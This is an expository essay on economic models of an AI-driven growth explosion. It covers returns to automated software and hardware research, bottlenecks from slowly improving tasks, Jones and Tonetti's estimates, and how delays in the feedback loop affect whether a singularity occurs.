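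A simplified version of the technological loop has two fields, software and hardware. AI labour here means the number of AI workers the economy can run, which depends on spending on computing, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how many AI workers a unit of computing power can run. Hardware research increases computing power per dollar, and software research increases the number of workers per unit of computing power. Suppose for now that spending stays constant.

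In the single-technology model, 1 percent more research capital eventually puts technology ξ/β percent ahead of its previous path. AI labour now takes the place of research capital. With s for software and h for hardware, 1 percent more AI labour leads to further AI labour of

gain = ξs/βs + ξh/βh

percent. The two terms add up because AI labour is proportional to both software and hardware quality.

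If machines do all software research but λ/β for software is only 0.8, software progress alone fizzles out. If machines also do 5 percent of hardware research, where λ/β is 5, this adds 0.25 to the gain, which is too little to cause an explosion by itself. Together, the two fields have a gain of 1.05, so growth is Type II.

### Paying for research out of output

Spending on computing will not stay constant if output rises. Let α be the exponent on ordinary capital, and let AI do a share a of the goods tasks that people do now. One percent more AI labour raises output by (1-α)a percent at once, and by a percent after ordinary capital has caught up. It also improves the general technology of the economy, g, by ξg/βg percent, which raises output by 1/(1-α) times as much. If computing receives a constant share of output, the gain becomes

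gain = ξs/βs + ξh/βh + a + ξg/((1-α)βg)

Without the terms for software and hardware, a gain above 1 is the same condition as γ > 1 in the single-technology model. The table shows what each kind of automation contributes if α is one third.

| Work that AI takes over | Assumed λ/β | Gain if AI does all of it | Gain if AI does 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.07 |
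| Hardware research | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Goods production | none | 1 | 0.05 |

The gains from full automation add up to 7.9, so if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth is explosive once that share exceeds 1/7.9, or just under 13 percent. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their model, also puts the threshold at 13 percent. The simplified version does not fully match their calibration, in which automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in goods production, compared with five times in the table.

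In the same column, doubling long-run growth requires automating 8 percent of tasks, which is most of the way to the threshold. Growth responds unevenly to automation because successive rounds of feedback multiply the effect of an initial improvement by 1/(1-gain). A gain of 0.5 doubles the effect, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

### A singularity within six years

The main simulation by Davidson and colleagues combines full automation of software research with 5 percent automation in the other sectors, and reaches a singularity within six years. With the table's values, the gain in this scenario is 1.7. Software alone contributes 1.39, which would be enough for an explosion without the other sectors. Their 5 percent automation matters more if returns in software are lower than the table assumes. It adds about 0.3 to the gain, which lowers the λ/β that software needs for an explosion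 from 1 to about 0.68.

The short time depends largely on how fast AI is already improving. According to the column, the world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, which means that software efficiency has roughly tripled every year. At this starting rate, even a power law with p = 0.15 would reach infinity in about six years. With the same feedback, a technology that grows by 2 percent a year would take more than 300 years.

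The other important assumption is that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so slow human tasks never cap output. Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year figure as a back-of-the-envelope calibration without such bottlenecks. They believe bottlenecks matter in reality, and show that growth can still be explosive despite them if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Full automation of software research is still some way off but no longer far-fetched. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If every laboratory reached 26 percent, software would contribute 0.36 to the gain.

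A singularity of this kind would be hard to see in output until very late. In the simplified model with λ = 1, if AI does 5 percent of the tasks in goods production and in research outside software, a millionfold rise in AI labour raises output by 58 percent before other inputs adjust and doubles the pace of that research. The model's output eventually becomes infinite, but only because a Cobb-Douglas function turns an infinite amount of any input into infinite output.

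### Estimating the returns

Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/β for computer chips as they did for the whole economy, by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by a little under 7 percent a year, so the ratio is about 5. Chan and colleagues point out that this estimate measures research effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. The returns to additional AI researchers alone would be lower.

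For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reported a ratio above 1 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They concluded that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if hardware stayed constant. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives a ratio of 1.39. These numbers are averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The ratios for the subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide 90 percent credible intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which software would not explode on its own.

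The difference between λ and β gives p = 0.39, the value in Li and colleagues' software example. Chan and colleagues find that, with the same initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ/β alone determines whether software growth explodes, but λ also affects when. If λ is 1 and the ratio is still 1.39, the blow-up comes after 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, it comes after 47 months.

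The ratio also depends on what counts as software quality. Existing estimates use training efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given ability, but the feedback loop depends on how much research the resulting systems can do. Chan and colleagues assume that effective research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, and call this assumption potentially questionable. If labour rose by only 0.7 percent for each 1 percent gain in efficiency, the ratio of 1.39 would fall to 0.97. But labour could rise by more than 1 percent, because one genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

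Ord calls the usual model a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion because it describes a growing number of AI workers of the same ability. Ord regards this model as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

Measuring research labour is difficult too. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field. If people in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their number grew faster, then research effort grew faster than this count implies and the estimated ratio is too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make the ratio too low.

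### Computing power and experiments

AI companies also acquired far more computing power over the years that these estimates cover. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the neural network design behind most language models), bring large gains only when training uses a lot of computing power. Part of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may therefore be due to chips. In a simulation of a software explosion, Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress.

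Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A summary of Ho and Whitfill's essay gives growth rates, based on AI laboratories, of about 110 percent a year for software quality, 85 percent for research labour and 130 percent for computing power. With labour as the only input, λ/β is 110/85, or 1.3. If computing power instead has an exponent of two thirds in research effort and labour an exponent of one third, total effort grew by 115 percent a year and the ratio falls to 0.96. If the stock of chips stops growing, AI can multiply only the labour, which has a third of the weight, so the relevant ratio for a software explosion is 0.32.

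Under Cobb-Douglas, unlimited labour can still make up for a fixed number of experiments, but under a lower elasticity it cannot. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83 between labour and computing power. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast. This surge would be large but, with β close to 1, brief. After about six months, software would be 30 times as efficient as at the start, and progress would have returned to its original pace. Without the surge, the same gain would take 22 months.

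This ceiling assumes that a given stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. But more efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. If useful experiments stay the same size, better software multiplies both the number of experiments and the number of AI workers. Research effort then rises in proportion to software quality, whatever the elasticity, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ exceeds β.

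The result changes if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can carry out a training run that is effectively twice as large. If experiments also have to be twice as large, the chips can run no more of them than before. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this possibility. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated research might improve such predictions.

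Even with enough computing power, the limits on parallel research would still apply. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that historical growth rates are therefore incomplete evidence. Software will not explode on its own if its quality grew more slowly than research effort. If quality grew faster, the outcome also depends on how quickly better tools, such as ways of coordinating many AI agents, raise the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel.

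Trammell suggests giving a well-defined research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Until someone runs such experiments, the best estimates support a software explosion only with low confidence. In a note for METR (2026), two economists who also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* write that the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They call their own calibration "very loose" and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

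### From intelligence to output

An explosion in the abilities of AI need not be an explosion in output. Aghion and colleagues separate the two in Example 4 of their paper, which divides work into cognitive and physical tasks, with productivity levels Ac and Ap. AI improves its own cognitive productivity according to

dAc/dt = Ac^(1+p)

For any positive p, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. Output immediately becomes infinite too if cognitive work can substitute for physical work with an elasticity of at least 1. But Aghion and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that production needs physical tasks, which would put a ceiling on output.

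Superintelligent AI could still find ways to make physical work more productive. Aghion and colleagues represent this by

dAp/dt = Ac^q F(K, L)

where F is some function of capital and labour, and q is the percentage by which physical progress speeds up when intelligence rises by 1 percent. They write that physical productivity clearly explodes as well if q is positive.

With capital and labour fixed, physical productivity becomes infinite at the blow-up date t* only if q is at least as large as p. Close to t*, intelligence is proportional to (t* - t)^(-1/p), so the speed of physical progress is proportional to (t* - t)^(-q/p). This speed becomes infinite at t*, but the total gain up to that date is finite if q is smaller than p.

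For example, suppose p is 0.5, intelligence will become infinite in two years, and physical productivity now rises by 2 percent a year. The table gives physical productivity as a multiple of today's level. The last column shows how much physical productivity would gain each year after some limit stopped intelligence at a million times its present level.

| q | When intelligence has risen a millionfold | At the blow-up date, without a limit | Yearly gain if intelligence stops at a millionfold |
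|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | infinite | 20 |
| 1 | 41 | infinite | 20,000 |

With q = 0.25, physical productivity is only 8 percent higher than today when intelligence becomes infinite. But if intelligence stops at a million times its present level, physical productivity then rises each year by 63 percent of today's level, more than 30 times the current annual gain. Most of the economic effect would then come after the intelligence explosion, so output during those two years could easily suggest that superintelligence made little difference.

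Nobody has measured q. Chan and colleagues give three reasons why it might be low: experiments take time, new technologies need supply chains for specialised materials, and companies have to comply with regulation. Accurate simulations could raise q by replacing some physical experiments.

Robots could extend the explosion to output more directly. If AI systems designed robots that could do all physical work, including building more robots, goods production would be fully automated. Growth would then be Type II if research used even a little capital. The robots could also build chip factories, which would strengthen the economic loop by letting higher output buy more AI labour. Without such robots, physical production would still depend on human workers after a software explosion. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the economic transformation but might not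 produce it on its own.

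## Essential tasks that improve slowly

The loop-gain condition assumes that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarcest task limits output. Partial automation can then bring the economy closer to that limit, but it cannot cause an explosion unless it keeps spreading to new tasks.

### The ceiling on output

Suppose that the elasticity is one half, all tasks are equally important, machines do a share x of them, and people do the rest. The production function that Aghion and colleagues use then becomes

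Y = A / (x²/K + (1-x)²/L)

More capital shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero but does not change the second. Output therefore stays below AL/(1-x)², however many machines the economy builds. This ceiling is 4AL if machines do half of the tasks, 100AL if they do 90 percent and 10,000AL if they do 99 percent. It rises steeply because people can concentrate on the few tasks that remain. For any elasticity E below 1, the ceiling is AL/(1-x)^(1/(1-E)).

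If automation of goods production stops before it is complete, output per person eventually grows only as fast as technology. In an earlier example, people kept 5 percent of the tasks and growth levelled off at 40 percent a year. With an elasticity of one half, growth in that economy would eventually fall back to 2 percent.

Effective research effort has a similar ceiling, S/(1-x)². If machines go from doing half of the research tasks to doing three quarters, the ceiling rises fourfold. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology ends up about 1.6 times as advanced as it would have been, but its growth rate returns to λn/β. So if automation stops partway in both sectors, growth is neither Type I nor Type II. If machines do all the research but people still do some of the tasks in goods production, output is eventually proportional to AL, and growth is Type II only if λ exceeds β.

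### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

A simple calculation shows how little an economy gains from perfecting only some of its tasks. With an elasticity of one half, 1/Y is a sum with one term for each task, and each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total spending. Infinite productivity in a task removes its term. Let θ now stand for the share of initial spending that goes to the perfected tasks. The sum shrinks to 1-θ of its former size, so output is multiplied by

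1/(1-θ)

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. In general, output rises by a factor of (1/(1-θ))^(E/(1-E)) (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). The table shows this factor.

| Share of initial spending (θ) | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
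| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough case for AI that does all cognitive work, assuming such work earns half of labour's two-thirds share of income. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 19 percent. But the formula holds everything else fixed, so the displaced workers produce nothing. If they moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the workforce there, output would rise by 48 percent instead.

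### Automating research a little at a time

Research automation might also continue forever without ever finishing. Aghion and colleagues consider the case in which machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining research tasks each year. With an elasticity of one half, the ceiling on research effort then rises by 2q a year, plus the growth rate n of the number of researchers. The growth rate of technology settles at

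λ(n + 2q)/β

For other elasticities, q/(1-E) replaces 2q.

Suppose that λ = 1, β = 0.5 and the number of researchers is constant. Growth would fade towards zero without automation and would be Type II with full automation. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, research effort grows by 2 percent a year and technology by 4 percent. After a century, people do only 37 percent of the research tasks they did at the start, but growth is still steady because those tasks hold back the rest.

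The formula requires research machines to multiply faster than the human ceiling rises. This condition easily fails if ideas get harder to find as quickly as the economy-wide estimates suggest. With λ = 1, β = 3, population growth of 1 percent and people making all the goods, technology can grow by at most 0.5 percent a year in the long run, the same rate as after research is fully automated. Automating 0.25 percent of the remaining tasks each year is enough to reach that rate. Faster automation does not raise long-run growth because the economy cannot build research machines quickly enough.

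### Slow tasks after full automation

Even when machines do everything, some tasks may improve slowly. Suppose better technology raises machines' productivity A at most goods tasks, but their productivity B at the remaining "slow" tasks follows its own path. As A rises, firms move more and more machines into the slow tasks, and output per machine approaches a ceiling proportional to B. In the long run, the economy behaves like Y = BK rather than Y = AK.

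The type of growth then depends on what happens to B. The table applies when machines also do all the research, β is positive, and machines can at least replace themselves.

| Productivity of the slow tasks (B) | Growth |
|---|---|
| Constant, or rising to a maximum | Neither type |
| Rising at a steady rate, whatever happens to A | Type I |
| Proportional to log A | Type I |
| Proportional to any positive power of A | Type II |

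In the first row, capital grows at most exponentially, which is too slow for technology to become infinite in finite time. The second row gives the same Type I explosion as automating only goods production, with B in place of A. In the last row, research also speeds up the slow tasks, so the full feedback loop returns, however small the power is. So slow tasks rule out Type II only if research has almost no effect on them, which might happen where energy or natural law limits progress.

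Growth that is neither Type I nor Type II can still be very fast. Suppose half the machines do slow tasks in the earlier economy, which saves a quarter of its output and initially grows by 3.3 percent a year. If A becomes extremely large and B stays fixed, output per machine doubles because the fast tasks no longer limit it, and doubles again because the machines that did those tasks move to the slow ones. Growth rises to 28 percent a year and stays there. If a tenth of the machines do slow tasks at first, output per machine rises a hundredfold, and output eventually doubles every month.

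### Jones and Tonetti's measurements

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much weak links have held back growth. They use official US data on private business from 1950 to 2023, and data on agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software. They want to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from more capital and labour. In private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year.

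In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself saves nothing, because the costs are equal at that moment. The benefit comes afterwards, if the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They divide productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = (gains by people + other gains) + capital's share of income × (gains by machines - gains by people)

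Separating the two requires knowing how fast machines have taken over tasks. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed the essential tasks in each sector and estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

When people have fewer tasks to do, each task gets more labour. At an elasticity of 0.3, this effect raises the productivity of labour by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. The measured increase was 2.3 percent, so people getting better at their tasks and other gains contributed almost nothing. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950, even with machines still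 improving at the tasks they already did.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation actually happened at half the estimated pace, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over need at least as much labour, on average, as those that people keep.

The evidence for an elasticity below 1 is better. Jones and Tonetti take their value of 0.3 from a review of many studies of capital and labour, and their data on computers also support a value below 1. Computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom, then fell to 3.0 percent while computing power kept multiplying. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have grown.

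### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with λ = 1 and β = 3. Research in their model uses ordinary output, so any machine that takes over a goods task also takes over part of research. The strength of the feedback is

Φ = (λ/β) × (mL + mK κ/(1-κ))

where κ is capital's long-run share of income, about 36 percent. The numbers mL and mK are the percentages by which people and machines get better at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. Like the loop gain, Φ gives Type II growth if it is above 1.

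With mL set to 0.5, Φ is 0.95 if machines everywhere improve as they have in private business (mK = 4.13). It is 2.06 if they improve as fast as in the computer industry (mK = 9.96). The outcome also depends on whether people keep any tasks.

| Tasks that people keep | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Explosion, but not within 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |
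| A share that shrinks towards zero | Growth slowly approaches 19 percent a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| 3 percent forever | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent | No explosion, and growth eventually slows |

At the private business pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. At the computer industry's pace, growth starts at 4.2 percent and nearly reaches 10 percent by 2040. A simple power law with the same feedback and starting rate would blow up after 23 years, while the simulation takes nearly 40. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links, although they call the power law only a rough approximation of their model.

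The type of growth is much less certain than the near-term forecast. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found a Φ of 1.40, so growth exploded even at the private business pace. The March version uses an elasticity of 0.3, and growth no longer explodes at that pace. Yet the forecast for 2060 fell only from 19 percent above trend to 13 percent.

Their rule of thumb for estimating Φ from data shows how close the March result is to the border:

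Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and the 3 is the growth rate of total output in percent. The formula gives just under 1 at an automation rate of 1.7 percent and 1 at 1.75 percent. Any higher rate gives Type II growth. No estimate from ChatGPT is precise enough to distinguish 1.7 from 1.8 percent.

### Jones's case for patience

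Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes this argument without equations. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks that automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

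US growth stayed near 2 percent a year through electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet, which gives this view some support. In slides from May 2026, Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may simply be the next one. Jones calls this outlook pessimistic but possible. Jones also cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held driverless races in 2005.

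In the slides, Jones still predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns in the essay that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who breaks a single link, for example by hacking the financial system, can do great damage.

The Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, is more definite than Jones, as its title indicates. It also puts the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs at 19 percent. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, that is the gain from replacing a third, and replacing half would give 35 percent.

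### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, as well as Erdil and Besiroglu, reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the range of automated tasks expands fast enough. A small extension of the ceiling formula shows how fast that is. Suppose that whenever technology improves by 1 percent, machines take over m percent of the tasks that people still do. With a constant population, the ceiling on output then rises in proportion to A^(1+m/(1-E)). If research receives a constant share of output, growth is Type II when

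λ(1 + m/(1-E)) > β

With λ/β at one third, an explosion requires m above 1 if the elasticity is 0.5, and above 1.4 if it is 0.3. Even at an elasticity of zero, where tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, any m above 2 is enough. An explosion therefore requires faster automation when tasks are complementary, but it remains possible even if machines never take over the last task.

Both sides can accept this mathematics, and they agree that there would be no explosion if people kept a fixed set of essential goods and research tasks forever. They disagree because they make different assumptions about four things.

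The pace of automation matters most. Jones and Tonetti base it on the past record of either the whole private sector or its fastest-improving industry. Davidson and colleagues, and Erdil and Besiroglu, allow AI to automate tasks faster than that, since a system that could replace a worker entirely would take over many tasks at once. At the historical pace, the share of tasks that people do falls by 1.7 percent a year and takes 41 years to halve. If AI halved it in ten years, the ceiling on output would rise by about 10 percent a year rather than 2.4 percent, at an elasticity of 0.3 and before counting any other improvement in technology.

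They also differ on whether any essential tasks will stay human. Jones and Tonetti simulate both cases. They suggest that people may keep some tasks for several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Erdil and Besiroglu focus on AI that can do most or all human work, which leaves few or no such tasks.

The third difference is the elasticity, which is 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti but 1 in Davidson and colleagues' six-year calibration. The claim that automation can happen fast enough to overcome weak links therefore depends on Davidson and colleagues' separate result for an elasticity below 1, not on the six-year figure.

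Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas with a λ/β of one third, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume higher returns for software and hardware.

Commentators outside academic economics have also focused on the pace. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes their disagreement largely to the weight economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario, in the May slides, reaches 13 percent.

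The historical record only partly supports either side. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the automation rate for private business has been fairly stable since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000, so it shows no sign of the acceleration an explosion would need. But the rate in software has risen substantially, to more than 4 percent a year. If the rest of the economy matched that rate, Φ would be about 2 by their rule of thumb, well inside the Type II range.

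## Delays in the feedback loop

The equations behind Type II growth assume that each improvement starts to produce the next one immediately. In practice, an idea for better AI has to go through experiments and a training run, and a better machine can't be made until someone builds the factory. Ord uses "generation time" for the time between an improvement and the next one it makes possible, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If there is a minimum generation time, Type II growth is impossible, however large each improvement is.

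### Adding up the rounds

Ord replaces the smooth curve with a staircase. Round n takes a time Tn and then raises technology by an amount ΔAn. Technology becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

T1 + T2 + T3 + … is finite

ΔA1 + ΔA2 + ΔA3 + … is infinite

If the times taken by successive rounds of improvement add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so technology is still finite on that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, technology never passes that total. But if the times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds take place by a finite date and carry technology past every level.

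Suppose that every round takes a year. Even if each round squares A, taking it from 2 to 4, 16 and then 256, A is still finite after ten years, at about 10^308. This is double-exponential growth, or Type I. The average doubling time is twelve months in the first year, six in the second and three in the third. Growth would reach a singularity if the doubling time halved with every doubling, but here it halves only once a year.

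If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on. Their total length grows without limit, though very slowly. The economy completes 82 rounds in five years and 12,366 in ten. If each round doubles A, growth is again Type I. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth is exponential.

If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years. Growth is then Type II even if each round adds only a fixed amount to A. After 20 rounds, about one minute of the two years remains, and the next round has to take about 30 seconds.

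The theorem requires a weaker condition than halving. Ord credits Hans Moravec, who modelled an explosion in computing speed, with finding nearly the exact threshold. There is no singularity if the nth generation of machines designs its successor n times as fast as the first generation did, but there is one after 1.64 years if it works n² times as fast.

The theorem classifies growth by what happens in the limit, so it can be a poor guide to how large A is at a given time. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes 10^600 in a little over two years, but the growth is Type I. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. This growth is Type II, but after 21 years and ten billion rounds A has gained only about 24, and the singularity is still 79 years away.

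### A fixed delay turns Type II into Type I

Research does not stop while a new model trains, so a staircase is not quite accurate either. Li and colleagues therefore keep the smooth equation but let improvements take a time D to reach the research workforce:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1-β) A(t-D)^λ

Here c is a constant. The AI researchers at work today run on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's technology. Following B = A^β instead of A simplifies this to

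dB/dt = C B(t-D)^(λ/β)

where C is another constant. The right-hand side contains only the past. If D is three months, the software that exists now and the software of the last three months determine all progress over the next three. A finite workforce makes finite progress in that time, and the same argument then applies to the following three months. So technology never becomes infinite, whatever the value of λ/β.

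If λ/β is above 1, growth with a delay is double-exponential. Once progress is fast, each delay period raises B to roughly the power λ/β, which multiplies log A by the same factor. With the estimate of 1.39 for AI software and a delay of three months, log A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. The table applies this delay to the earlier software example, which starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and assumes that no better software is waiting for deployment at the start.

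| Months | Software quality without a delay | With a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 26 | 4.8 |
| 16 | about 4,100 | 9 |
| 24 | past the blow-up date | 52 |
| 36 | past the blow-up date | about 4,800 |

Because the delay recurs in every round, it adds about 20 months to the time a several-thousandfold rise takes, much more than the length of a single delay.

The result depends on where the delay enters. Li and colleagues note that the result does not cover a system with an additional, instantaneous feedback channel. Such a channel would restore the singularity if it were strong enough on its own. But if every channel has some minimum delay, even a second, the argument that progress in each period is finite still holds.

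A delay also slows growth that is Type I even without one. Suppose that in the economy where machines produce all goods and technology improves by 2 percent a year, new machines start work two years after the economy pays for them. Ignoring wear and tear, capital grows by about 21 percent a year when technology has quadrupled, compared with 33 percent without the delay. When technology has improved a hundredfold, capital grows by about 103 percent a year instead of 833 percent. The growth rate still has no upper limit, but it rises only roughly in line with the logarithm of technology.

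### Improvements at random moments

Generation times may also be unpredictable. Li and colleagues have a model in which improvements arrive at random times, with no delay. In the software example, if each improvement doubles A, the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. Any actual wait can be longer or shorter than its average, but the total wait is certain to be finite if the averages have a finite sum, and is otherwise certain to be infinite. Randomness therefore leaves the threshold for Type II unchanged and only replaces the single blow-up date with a probability distribution.

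The width of that distribution depends on the size of the improvements. In every row of the table, software initially improves at the same average percentage rate.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average time to blow-up | Middle 90 percent of cases | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
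| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 percent |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 percent |

The date is harder to predict when progress comes from a few large improvements than from many small ones, because variations in the waiting times average out over many improvements. In the last row, the wait for the first improvement accounts for 15 of the 25 months on average.

The relative uncertainty of a forecast stays the same as the date approaches, even for someone who knows every parameter. If each improvement doubles A, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the expected wait for the next improvement, and the middle 90 percent of cases lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait. Li and colleagues conclude that a response that takes a year to prepare has to start while the expected wait is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time.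 In their example, the expected wait is 4.5 months at the start, so it would already be too late.

Li and colleagues prove that a fixed delay still prevents a singularity when the model includes randomness. Whether this version also settles into double-exponential growth is an open question.

### Which delays could shrink?

Better AI could shorten delays in the feedback loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues this for training runs, which took about three months for the best models at the time. Developers normally use a gain in training efficiency to make a more capable model, but they could instead train an equally capable model in half the time if they can spread the work over enough chips.

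The note estimates that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double six times, because developers use one doubling to shorten the training run. This lowers p in the power law from 1/5 to 1/6, so the blow-up comes 20 percent later, but growth is still Type II. Retraining has a larger effect if the pace of progress would otherwise double with every doubling of software, since it then halves p from 1 to 1/2.

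Retraining causes a longer delay if full automation arrives before training runs have had time to shrink. In a spreadsheet model that starts with a 100-day run, Forethought finds that software takes 16 months to become infinite, compared with five months without retraining. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining only about doubles the time.

These results do not contradict Li and colleagues' theorem, because the note lets retraining speed up without limit. That assumption is reasonable for the first few halvings but hard to believe indefinitely. A training run is a long series of updates that each start from the result of the last, so adding chips cannot make them all happen at once.

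Some software improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no retraining. Ord puts the generation time for redesigning the software around a model at seconds, compared with months for better training methods. But Ord expects these quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same.

Hardware takes longer to improve. Ord's example is that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades to develop. AI could shorten the design work, and robots could build factories around the clock, but transporting materials and letting concrete harden would still take time. The minimum length of a physical experiment depends on what it measures. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

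So far, these limits do not seem to be holding AI research back much. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But a faster pace could come from larger gains per round, shorter rounds, or both. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would help to distinguish between these causes.

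### When the fastest phase ends

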